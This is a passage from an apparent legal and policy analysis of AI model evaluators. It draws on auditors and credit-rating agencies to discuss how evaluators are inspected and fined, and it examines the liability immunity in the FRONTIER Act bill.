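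AI inspectors could also test an evaluator by giving it a model in which they have planted a flaw, which would be very hard to do with company accounts. American clinical laboratories face a similar test, in which they analyze samples whose contents the examiners already know. In the previous section's invented example, a deep evaluation catches 90 percent of dangerous models and a cheap one 60 percent. Suppose the regulator sends each evaluator five such models a year and investigates any that misses two or more. It would investigate about 66 percent of the evaluators that do cheap evaluations and 8 percent of those that do deep ones. Insurers waiting for real disasters would need many years to learn as much. Some developers would have to submit the planted models on the regulator's behalf so that evaluators couldn't tell them from ordinary work.

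Fines can be far smaller than damages and still deter, because inspectors can catch bad work much more often than it comes to light through a disaster. In the same example, the evaluator would pay $2 million for the deep test only if it stood to lose $500 million in damages. If inspectors check one evaluation in four and always recognize a cheap one, an $8 million fine is enough, and if they check every evaluation, the fine can fall to $2 million. Frequent inspection therefore suits small nonprofits, because a single $8 million fine might close them.

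Sarbanes-Oxley originally limited the PCAOB's fines on a firm to $2 million for an ordinary violation and $15 million for an intentional or reckless one, with later increases for inflation. In this example, the limit for ordinary violations would be too low unless inspectors checked nearly everything. A drafter should also prohibit developers from reimbursing an evaluator's fines.

Inspections can fail when the people being inspected learn in advance which work will be examined. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and some KPMG employees then reviewed and altered the files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A sudden improvement in an evaluator's inspection results with no visible change in its methods is therefore worth investigating, as Kramer suggests. A disaster involving an evaluation that inspectors had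 recently approved is also worth investigating. If an evaluator is repeatedly fined for the same fault, the fines are too low.

### Suspensions, signatures and bars on individuals

Suspension works best against an evaluator that clients can replace. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small audit firm, after finding that it had faked compliance with auditing standards in work that fed into more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but there were plenty of other firms of that size. If a regulator of AI evaluators repeatedly finds serious faults and never suspends anyone, it has probably decided that losing an evaluator would be too disruptive. Narrower penalties, such as a ban on new clients or on one type of evaluation, would then be more credible. The power to withdraw an accredited evaluator's license raises the same difficulty under the FRONTIER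 Act bill and in California.

A personal signature gives the signer a reason to resist the client. Britain has required the lead audit partner to sign in their own name since 2009, and Carcello and Li (2013) found signs of better audits afterwards, along with higher fees. The United States has required firms to disclose the partner's name since 2017 but does not require a personal signature. For AI evaluations, the signer should be able to refuse clearance without a manager's permission and without being punished by their employer. The arrangement has failed if junior staff sign reports that their superiors wrote, or if signers who refuse are replaced by their employers.

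Barring individuals is especially useful when there are few evaluators, because the organization can keep working without the person responsible. A bar requires evidence of what the person knew and did, a fair hearing, and a public register that other evaluators must check before hiring. In the Waste Management case, the evidence came from Andersen's own records, where its partners had written down the errors they decided to tolerate. A bar should cover management and consulting as well as signing reports. Otherwise, an evaluator could put the barred person in charge of risk, the job Andersen gave one of its Waste Management partners.

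## Exempting evaluators from liability: the record of the credit-rating agencies

Congress put company auditors under closer supervision in 2002 and left investors able to sue them. By contrast, for 28 years American regulators required many investors to use credit ratings, while a federal rule and the constitutional protection of free speech shielded the rating agencies from most claims that a rating was careless. When top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, many critics blamed this protection. It probably contributed to the collapse, but less than the agencies' fees and models did.

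### How ratings became compulsory

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. AAA, the highest rating, should mean that default is extremely unlikely. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business.

Investors were originally free to ignore ratings. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognized, and regulators of insurers and money-market funds later adopted similar rules. As a result, an institution might be unable to buy a security that lacked a high rating, whatever it thought of the agency.

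Investors used to pay for the ratings by subscription. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the debt instead. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) attributes the change partly to photocopiers, which had made it easy to pass reports around.

Compulsory ratings can sell even if they contain no information. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam's *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* explains this with an economic model from 2013. Issuers pay for an inflated AAA because it lets regulated investors hold the security, even when those investors know that the agency did little work. Without the regulation, nobody would pay for such a rating. A law that forbids releasing an AI model without a clearance would create the same kind of demand, so the legislature would need something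 other than customer demand to make evaluators do the work.

### Rule 436(g) and the opinion defense

A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an expert, such as an auditor, who consents to have an opinion included in that document is liable to buyers if the opinion is materially wrong. The expert can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably, so the buyer does not have to prove carelessness.

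In 1982 the SEC adopted Rule 436(g), which exempted the rating agencies it recognized from liability as experts. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that their ratings no longer counted as part of a registration statement prepared or certified by an expert. A company could therefore include its rating in the statement without the agency's consent, and buyers could not sue the agency under section 11.

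The other protection came from the First Amendment. The agencies argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public concern, like a newspaper's view of a company. If a court agrees, a claimant must prove more than carelessness. The claimant must prove "actual malice", which means that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A federal court accepted this argument in the Enron litigation, although the agencies had rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. In Compuware v. Moody's (2007), a federal appeals court also called a company's credit rating a predictive opinion that stated no fact that could be proved false.

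Neither protection covered fraud. Rule 436(g) also mattered only for securities registered for public sale, because section 11 does not apply to private sales.

### How the top-rated mortgage securities performed

Banks turned risky home loans into AAA securities by setting the order in which investors would lose money. A mortgage-backed security pools payments from thousands of loans and divides them among several slices. Missed payments reduce the lowest slice first, so the top slice can be fairly safe even if many borrowers default. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with slices of other securities, often the riskier ones, to produce a new top slice that an agency may rate AAA.

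The agencies abruptly changed their minds about these securities. On July 10, 2007, S&P warned that it might downgrade 612 classes of subprime mortgage securities, and large-scale downgrades followed two days later. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. CDOs did even worse. S&P had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at about 0.12 percent. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

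Losses on ordinary mortgage securities, however, were much smaller than these downgrade figures suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA securities had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013, and concluded that the agencies' misrating of them was modest. Subprime AAA securities lost only 0.42 percent, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Losses on all the private mortgage securities in the study were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 percent of their pre-crisis value, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

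These results are a useful corrective, but they cover mortgage securities and not the CDOs that banks built from them. They also measure what an investor had lost by 2013, and an investor who had to sell in 2008 would have lost far more. The agencies' worst failures therefore involved the more complex products, which had a short history and depended heavily on the agencies' models.

### Models, fees and the exemption

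A rating model can greatly understate risk if it wrongly assumes that defaults are independent. Suppose the top slice of a CDO loses money only if all four of the securities beneath it default, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. If all four depend on house prices and always default together, it is 1 in 10. An AI evaluator who treats 300 refusals of closely related requests as 300 independent tests makes a similar mistake.

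Poor models and issuer payment were linked causes at S&P, because its managers considered revenue when they updated a model. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which it agreed to in 2015, S&P acknowledged that a former head of its CDO group had resisted changes that he believed would reduce its market share. S&P planned to release a new version of its CDO model in July 2005, but slowed the release after an investment bank complained that S&P would lose its advantage in rating certain risky CDOs.

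Business concerns also affected downgrades. In February 2007, S&P's monitoring staff proposed public warnings on parts of about 30 mortgage deals. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new deals approved warnings on only 11. Until July, S&P kept rating CDOs built largely from subprime securities without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected.

Better evidence on how payment affects ratings comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, and Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. These changes came long before Rule 436(g), so issuer payment can raise ratings without that exemption.

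The exemption itself explains less, because banks sold many of the most complex products privately, where section 11 would not have applied anyway. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds also paid for their ratings, and the agencies had the same legal protections when rating these bonds. Yet Dimitrov and colleagues examined 26,625 corporate bond ratings from 2006 to May 2012 and found no default within a year of an investment-grade rating. Their sample leaves out financial companies, including Lehman Brothers, which failed with an investment-grade rating. Even so, the agencies did reasonably well where they had decades of experience, despite being exempt and being paid by issuers.

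Nobody has measured how much liability would have changed mortgage ratings. It might have given S&P's monitoring staff a stronger argument in February 2007, when their managers were worried about losing business. But the agencies would still have needed a good model of a nationwide fall in house prices.

### What American investors recovered

The best-known claims concerned structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which sold short-term debt to buy longer-term assets, including mortgage securities and CDOs. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank et al v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), investors sued Moody's, S&P and Morgan Stanley over an SIV called Cheyne. According to PLANSPONSOR, Judge Shira Scheindlin noted that the agencies had received more than three times their normal fees, on condition that they gave the desired ratings.

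Claims Journal (2009) reported that Scheindlin refused to give the agencies the broadest free-speech protection because they had distributed these ratings to "a select group of investors". She also held that an investor can challenge an opinion if the speaker does not genuinely and reasonably believe it, or if it has no basis in fact. She let the fraud claims proceed but dismissed the others, including negligence. In 2010 she refused to let the investors sue as a class, and in April 2013 the case settled two weeks before trial, according to Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm.

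CalPERS, California's public pension fund, did better with a claim for negligent misrepresentation. It had put about $1.3 billion into three structured investment vehicles (SIVs) with top ratings and lost "hundreds of millions, and perhaps more than $1 billion". It alleged that an agency earned $300,000 to $1 million for rating a typical SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of the same size, and that the agencies had helped design the SIVs they rated.

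In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014), the California Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim. It found Scheindlin's reasoning about private distribution persuasive, but left the free-speech question open because the parties still disputed how public the ratings had been. The agencies also relied on a 2006 federal law that prohibits states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. The court held that the law did not clearly abolish lawsuits over misleading ratings. Legislation setting national standards for AI evaluations should therefore state whether those standards displace state negligence claims, or the parties will spend years arguing over it.

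Orrick's *S&P Settles RMBS Lawsuits for $1.375 Billion* reports that S&P settled with CalPERS in February 2015. S&P paid $125 million and Moody's paid $130 million a year later, together about 20 percent of what CalPERS had invested. CalPERS was a rich, determined claimant with an unusually well-documented loss, and it still waited almost six years for the first payment.

Governments recovered much more. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, half as a federal penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The federal lawsuit relied on a 1989 law against fraud affecting banks. S&P had published a code promising that fees would not influence its ratings. It argued that such promises were "puffery", or vague sales talk, but the trial judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. An AI evaluator that publishes an independence policy and breaks it could face a similar claim, even if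 a statute protected it from negligence suits.

Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay nearly $864 million, of which $437.5 million went to the Justice Department and the rest to states, according to Orrick. The Justice Department said Moody's had acknowledged using a more lenient standard than its published one. Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law. Both settlements punished the agencies about a decade after the ratings, too late to warn investors.

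### Bathurst: a court finds a AAA rating negligent

In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro created a product called a constant proportion debt obligation, which used borrowed money to bet on the creditworthiness of large companies. S&P rated it AAA. A firm called Local Government Financial Services sold it to 13 councils in New South Wales between November 2006 and June 2007. According to Greenacre and O’Connor, in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, its value soon fell to less than a tenth of what the councils had paid. They lost an estimated A$30 million.

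In November 2012 Justice Jagot of Australia's Federal Court held S&P, ABN Amro and the seller liable. S&P had no contract with the councils, but it had let ABN Amro use the rating in its marketing. Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains that S&P had also based the rating only on information from ABN Amro. S&P argued that a rating is only an opinion. The judge accepted that the rating was an opinion, but held that by publishing it S&P also represented that it had reasonable grounds for the AAA rating and had taken reasonable care in forming it, which was untrue.

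This approach deals with the opinion defense because a court has to decide only whether S&P did the work a reader would assume it had done, not whether "AAA" was true on the day S&P wrote it. Readers of an AI clearance would make a similar assumption about the evaluator's work, which is another reason for the evaluator to list the tests it left out.

Jagot made each of the three defendants pay a third of the councils' loss, according to Mondaq's *Landmark case finds financial institution reseller and ratings agency liable*. That is a large share for an evaluator, and would be $400 million in the $1.2 billion version of the hospital case. A court in that case would also have to account for the attacker's responsibility, whereas there was no criminal to blame for the councils' loss. Jagot also rejected the argument that the global financial crisis was the real cause of the loss, in a passage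 reproduced in *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012). A AAA rating meant partly that the product could survive bad markets, just as a misuse clearance means partly that a model can resist misuse.

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in June 2014 (Jones Day, *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, 2014). According to CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, investors who can assess a product themselves, or who buy a simpler one, would find it much harder to establish a duty of care. This limit would not apply to the hospital patients, who had no chance to assess anything.

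Bathurst is also evidence about whether the American exemption caused the agencies' carelessness. Australian law gave S&P no equivalent of Rule 436(g) and no First Amendment defense, but S&P was still careless. It may have thought a successful lawsuit unlikely, since no court had yet held a rating agency liable to investors with whom it had no contract. The mere possibility of liability was evidently not enough to make it check the bank's information.

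### How the agencies escaped the repeal of Rule 436(g)

The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, repealed Rule 436(g) effective July 22, 2010. A company that wanted to include a rating in its registration statement now needed the agency's consent, and an agency that consented became liable as an expert under section 11.

The agencies refused to consent. This caused an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which are built from debts such as car loans and mortgages. SEC rules required the issuer to disclose any minimum rating on which the sale depended, but the issuer could not do so without the agency's consent. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, which stopped a sale of securities backed by Ford car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite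 Problems in ABS Market*.

The SEC's staff gave way on the first day and issued a "no-action letter", a statement that they will not recommend enforcement against conduct that would otherwise break the rules. The letter let issuers of asset-backed securities omit the ratings for six months, and Ford's sale went ahead. In November the staff extended the relief "pending further notice". The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) explained that the agencies were still refusing and that registered sales would otherwise be impossible. Companies selling ordinary bonds received separate guidance, which Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) describes as essentially preserving the status quo.

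Investors went on using the ratings, which they could find outside the registration statement, where section 11 does not apply. Massachusetts objected in 2011, saying it had welcomed Dodd-Frank for imposing "a duty of competence" on the agencies. The temporary relief had been in force for more than 11 years by January 2022, when ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), to withdraw it. The SEC may have done so since, which a drafter can check on its website before citing the relief as current.

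Liability under Section 11 depends on the expert's consent, so the agencies could avoid it by withholding consent. They could refuse together without losing business, because issuers still needed ratings. AI evaluators might also refuse if a legislature made clearances compulsory and imposed heavy liability on the same day. Unlike the agencies, they might refuse because one claim could bankrupt them.

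A legislature can reduce the danger by making acceptance of liability a condition of accreditation, so that an evaluator cannot refuse liability and still do the evaluations the law requires. It should first find out how many evaluators would accept these terms and whether insurers will cover them. If too few would accept, it can lower the amount of liability or openly delay the requirement. The SEC's staff could do neither in July 2010, and they suspended the effect of an Act of Congress by letter.

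### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' exposure in other ways. An investor suing for securities fraud could now plead the required guilty state of mind by alleging that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security. The SEC could now suspend an agency's recognition for a type of security if the agency's ratings were inaccurate. These provisions took effect at once, and Dimitrov and colleagues treat them as more important for their results than the repeal of Rule 436(g).

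Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings from January 2006 to July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act passed, with ratings from then until May 2012. After adjusting for differences in the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a "false warning", meaning such a rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, falling by an average of 0.65 percent after the Act, compared with 1.02 percent before. The researchers conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, since they are much more likely to be sued over ratings that are too high than over ratings that are too low.

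They checked this explanation by comparing industries. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully where Fitch had a small market share. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, while in the others they rose by only about a third. The effects also grew stronger as the bill came closer to passing.

The study had no unaffected group for comparison, because the Act covered all American corporate bonds at once. Without the adjustments, the share of false warnings fell from 44.8 percent to 39.2 percent, because companies were recovering from the recession. The study's definition of a false warning is also very broad. If a bond has a 4 percent chance of defaulting within a year and the agency correctly rates it as speculative, the study will count that rating as a false warning 96 times out of 100. Extending the period to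 two years did not change the results, but the same objection applies.

Jankowitsch and colleagues challenge the finding that ratings became less informative. They studied 1,180 rating events between 2003 and May 2014, and separated the crisis from the calmer years before it. Prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues count the crisis as part of the period before Dodd-Frank, which alone could make later downgrades look uninformative. Compared with the years before the crisis, downgrades of simple companies' bonds moved prices by an extra 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points after Dodd-Frank. The price reaction to downgrades of complex companies' bonds did not change significantly.

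This second comparison is stronger evidence about how informative the ratings were, but it does not rule out that the agencies were too cautious. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that they waited for more evidence in a company's accounts before upgrading the company. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) found that companies with low ratings also cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

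The difference between simple and complex companies is the most worrying result for AI. More legal pressure seems to have improved ratings where companies were easy to check, and frontier models are hard to check. Jankowitsch and colleagues also found that ratings improved mainly on bonds that insurers and mutual funds held little of. The removal of rating-based rules after Dodd-Frank affected insurers and mutual funds less, and they still used ratings to calculate how much capital they needed or to decide which bonds they could hold. Liability may therefore improve evaluations less when clearance is compulsory, because the developer has to buy one however poor it is.

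### Europe's middle course

The EU chose a position between immunity and ordinary negligence. Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency broke one of a long list of rules intentionally or with gross negligence and the breach affected the rating. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. The agency can limit its liability in advance if the limit is reasonable and proportionate. ESMA's *Article 35a Civil liability* shows that the article leaves the meaning of basic terms such as "gross negligence" and "damage" to national law.

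Claimants have hardly used the article, and no well-known judgment has awarded an investor damages under it. In 2018 an appeal court in Düsseldorf held that the article did not cover investors who had relied on a company's rating rather than the rating of a particular security, according to Allen & Overy's *First German decision holding credit rating agency liable to investors*. The title refers to a Berlin court's decision against an agency, which was apparently made under ordinary German law.

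Investors have brought few claims under the article. This could mean that the agencies have behaved well, but the article is also very hard to use. The investor must give the court accurate and detailed information about the agency's breach and its effect on the rating, although most of the evidence is in the agency's files. Countries define the key terms differently, and an investor may first have to argue about which country's law applies.

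Under a similar rule, the hospital patients would lose unless retraining tests were on the official list, and even then they would have to show that skipping one was grossly negligent. A legislature that chooses this compromise should define gross negligence itself and give claimants access to the evaluator's test records. It could also presume gross negligence when an evaluator skips a prescribed test without disclosing the omission.

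### Whether an AI clearance is protected speech

No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects an evaluator who carelessly clears an AI model. If it does, an American legislature could not fully solve the problem by statute, because patients would have to prove actual malice even if the statute required only negligence.

The rating cases help evaluators who publish their clearances. Courts refused the protection mainly when an agency had given its rating only to a small group of investors. By that reasoning, a clearance posted online deserves more protection than a report sent privately to one hospital chain, because it concerns a matter of great public interest. This would be strange, since the published clearance can mislead far more people.

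A compulsory clearance is still unlikely to receive full First Amendment protection. Audit opinions on public companies are just as widely available, and auditors are liable for them under section 11. In Dodd-Frank, Congress declared that the rating agencies' work was fundamentally commercial and should carry the same liability as auditors' work. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that speech by professionals generally deserves less protection, but it also described malpractice claims as a traditional way for states to regulate professional conduct. An accredited evaluator's signature does more than contribute to public debate, because it permits a release.

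The closest case involving physical injury is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty would discourage publishing. But the publisher had not examined any mushrooms, while an evaluator is paid to test the particular model it clears.

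The case for protecting voluntary reviews is stronger. METR's published criticism of a developer's risk report resembles journalism or scholarship, especially if METR receives no fee for it and nobody needs its approval to release a model. A statute could reasonably leave such work under the actual-malice rule and apply a negligence standard only to compulsory clearances. Otherwise evaluators might stop publishing their doubts.

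A drafter can also reduce the constitutional risk by having the statute require the evaluator to certify facts, such as which tests it ran, on which version of the model and with what results, separately from its opinion of the model's risk. A court can find that a statement about a completed test is false without judging anyone's opinion. Patients would still need to prove that the false statement led to the release, but the dispute over free speech would be much narrower.

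A free-speech defense can delay a case even when it fails. California lets defendants ask a court to dismiss weak lawsuits aimed at their speech on public issues, and to appeal at once if the court refuses. CalPERS sued the rating agencies in July 2009 and was still defending its right to continue in May 2014. Unlike a pension fund, a patient who can no longer work may have to accept a poor settlement rather than wait that long. A state that allows negligence claims over compulsory clearances should therefore exempt those claims from this procedure.

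## Drafting an immunity for AI evaluators: the FRONTIER Act clause

Rule 436(g) still let investors sue the rating agencies for fraud. A bill before Congress would give licensed AI evaluators (IVOs) much broader protection. Under section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), victims of an AI catastrophe could not sue an IVO for carelessness, and owners of destroyed property could not sue it even if it lied.

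Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Obernolte's office, lists four cosponsors, two from each party. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an IVO to continuously assess whether their safety framework and precautions are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

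Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO can therefore properly clear a model it knows to be dangerous, and a later disaster would not prove that the clearance was wrong. For example, a 20 percent chance of causing $1.2 billion of harm is an expected loss of $240 million, which is acceptable if the expected benefits are $5 billion.

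### The clause line by line

Section 5(q) has six main parts:

1. It protects an IVO that held a license at the time of its assessment.
2. It bars all federal and state claims for loss relating to the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model that the IVO assessed.
3. It makes one exception, for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The injured person or a representative can sue, but only in federal court.
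4. The claimant must prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by "clear and convincing evidence".
5. An IVO that followed the Act and all of the Under Secretary's applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations has a complete defense.
6. The claimant cannot obtain the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and, if it does ask, until the court has ruled.

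Immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment, so an IVO that later loses its license keeps its immunity for earlier work. The clause makes no exception for an IVO that got its license by misleading the Under Secretary about its methods.

The standard of proof matters most for causation. Courts place "clear and convincing" between the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not and the criminal standard, without fixing a percentage. Suppose an IVO saw a model's safeguards fail and hid the result. The bill does not forbid release without a favorable report, so an honest report might not have stopped the release. Assume an 80 percent chance that it would have, and a 70 percent chance that the attacker would then have found no substitute. The chance that an honest report would have prevented the attack is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The patients would win under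 the ordinary standard but probably lose under the "clear and convincing" standard.

The hospital patients would also have to describe the evaluator's state of mind before seeing its files. The developer must publish each assessment report but can redact it, and the public could not use freedom of information law to get the Commerce Department's copy. The women who won against TÜV in France had the file from a criminal investigation. The patients' best route would be to sue the developer, which section 5(q) does not protect, and then use the documents from that case against the evaluator.

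The defense for following the rules would not protect an evaluator that knowingly misrepresents something, because the rules ban knowing misrepresentation. But it would protect an evaluator that knows the official tests are inadequate. If the regulations require tests of the original model and never mention retraining, an evaluator could run only those tests, report accurately what it did, and be safe from suit even if it expected someone to use retraining to remove the safeguards.

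### The emergency-medicine law behind the clause

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, and much of section 5(q) follows that Act closely. The PREP Act protects companies, officials and health workers who supply or administer vaccines, drugs and devices in a declared public health emergency. Under its definition, a claimant must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Under the Act, this standard is stricter than recklessness.

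The last part of the definition fits rare disasters poorly. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so an evaluator that hid the danger could argue that harm was never "highly probable". A court might reject this argument because it would excuse a lie about almost any unlikely catastrophe, but the definition's wording supports it. A drafter who keeps the exception should replace this definition with one written for evaluators, such as knowingly making a false statement about a test or knowingly concealing a result.

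PREP Act immunity begins when the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration specifying the threat, the products and the period covered. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would need no emergency and would have no end date. The PREP Act also gives health workers and program planners a defense for following official recommendations, but only if someone reported the injury to the health authorities within seven days of its discovery. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent condition.

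The FRONTIER Act bill's most important omission is a compensation fund. The bill copies the PREP Act's immunity, but the PREP Act also set up a fund in exchange for taking away the right to sue. That fund pays people who were seriously injured, or the survivors of those who died, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

Even the original fund has worked badly. People must apply within a year of receiving the vaccine or treatment. The fund covers medical costs and lost income that other insurance does not, but pays nothing for pain and suffering. By the end of 2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and fewer than 50 had been paid. Claimants had to show with strong medical evidence that the product caused the injury, which is difficult for a new vaccine. Proving the cause of injury would be easier for a patient whose ventilator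 stopped during a cyberattack, but a fund for AI victims would still have to decide whether a particular model had contributed to the attack.

### The hospital attack under section 5(q)

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The large version of the invented case exceeds both thresholds, with 60 serious injuries and $1.2 billion in property losses, while the small version is below both, with 10 injuries and $300 million in losses.

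A careless evaluator would therefore be immune in the large version but could be sued for negligence in the small one. If each patient lost $2 million, 10 patients could claim $20 million in total, while 60 patients with $120 million of losses could claim nothing. When 50 people are seriously injured and property losses are below the limit, all 50 can sue, but if there is a 51st serious injury, none of the injured can.

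Lawyers on both sides would argue against their usual interests. The patients' lawyers would try to show that some injuries were not "serious", a term the bill does not define here, while the evaluator's lawyers would try to show that the disaster was bigger than it seemed. They would also dispute what counts as one incident. If the attacker hit six hospitals on six different days and injured 10 people at each, the evaluator would be immune if a court counted the attacks as one incident, but liable for negligence if it counted them as six.

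An evaluator could try to extend its immunity to the small version by arguing that the model posed a catastrophic risk on the day of release, and that this risk "materialized" in the attack even though fewer people were hurt than might have been. The patients have the better reading, since a risk of more than 50 serious injuries has not materialized if 10 people are injured. But the phrase is vague enough that the parties could litigate it for a year. A drafter could prevent this by stating that the limits apply to the harm that occurred.

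Under the bill, a disaster is catastrophic only if it is large enough and happens in one of several ways. For the hospital attack, the relevant way is that the model gave help with a cyberweapon, and that help was "not publicly available". The definition excludes information that anyone could have found in a similar form outside AI models.

This conflicts with the evaluator's best defense on causation, which was that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. If the attacker could have copied the method from a public website, the evaluator may win on causation but lose its immunity. If the only substitute was another AI model, the evaluator can probably use both the causation defense and the immunity, because the exclusion does not cover information from other models. To claim immunity, the evaluator must also argue that the disaster was foreseeable, which is awkward because it failed to foresee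 it.

Property owners do worst because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. In the large version, hospitals with $1.2 billion of losses could recover nothing from an IVO that had deliberately concealed a failed test, while in the small version they could sue it for ordinary carelessness. Shielding a dishonest evaluator from property claims does not help honest evaluators, and a drafter could remove that protection by extending the exception to property damage.

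### Most open-weight developers fall outside the top tier

The immunity also depends on the developer's size, because the bill defines an "assessment" as a licensed IVO's review of a "very large frontier developer". A developer is in this group if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. It must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies qualify.

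Several well-known developers of open-weight models almost certainly do not exceed both limits, including the French company Mistral, the American nonprofit Ai2, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of them is known to have spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also published open-weight models and probably exceed both limits. The Under Secretary could raise the limits by regulation but could not lower them, so covering a smaller developer that published a dangerous model would require an Act of Congress.

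If the developer in the hospital case were one of the smaller companies, it would not need an IVO. It could hire one voluntarily, but the patients would argue that the review was not an "assessment" and that the immunity did not apply, even in the $1.2 billion version. Evaluators of smaller developers, which are likely to be smaller and poorer themselves, would have no protection.

The definition also causes problems at the top of the market. An IVO assesses a developer's framework, governance and precautions, but the immunity covers a "frontier model assessed by the IVO". An IVO that reviewed the framework without examining the particular model might not count as having assessed that model. It is also unclear whether the immunity covers the attacker's retrained version. The bill expressly extends emergency orders to modified models, but section 5(q) has no such language. A court would probably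 still apply the immunity to the retrained version, because the developer's release of the original model contributed to the harm, but a drafter should settle both points in the text.

### The auditor and others left unprotected

Section 4(c) of the bill requires a separate annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own published framework. The requirement applies to any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. The auditor must be technically competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but it needs no license. Section 5(q) gives the auditor no immunity, so a victim could sue it for negligence under state law, however large the disaster.

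The very large developers need both the audit and the IVO's assessment. An IVO that performed both might also be immune for careless auditing, because the clause bars all claims related to the catastrophe, regardless of which work was at fault. An unlicensed firm doing the same audit would have no such protection, so licensed IVOs would have a considerable advantage in competing for audits. The sponsors may not have intended this.

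The clause protects "an IVO" and does not mention its employees. Yet the bill requires the IVO's lead assessment partner to sign each report and personally certify that it is accurate. The patients could try to sue that person instead of the organization, much as the injured passenger in Adler v. Dickson sued the ship's master. The PREP Act, by contrast, expressly covers employees and agents. It is also unclear whether the clause protects subcontractors, because the bill places them "in the place of" the IVO but lists only the obligations they take on. A small laboratory that tested cyberattack abilities for an IVO could be the only evaluator a victim can sue.

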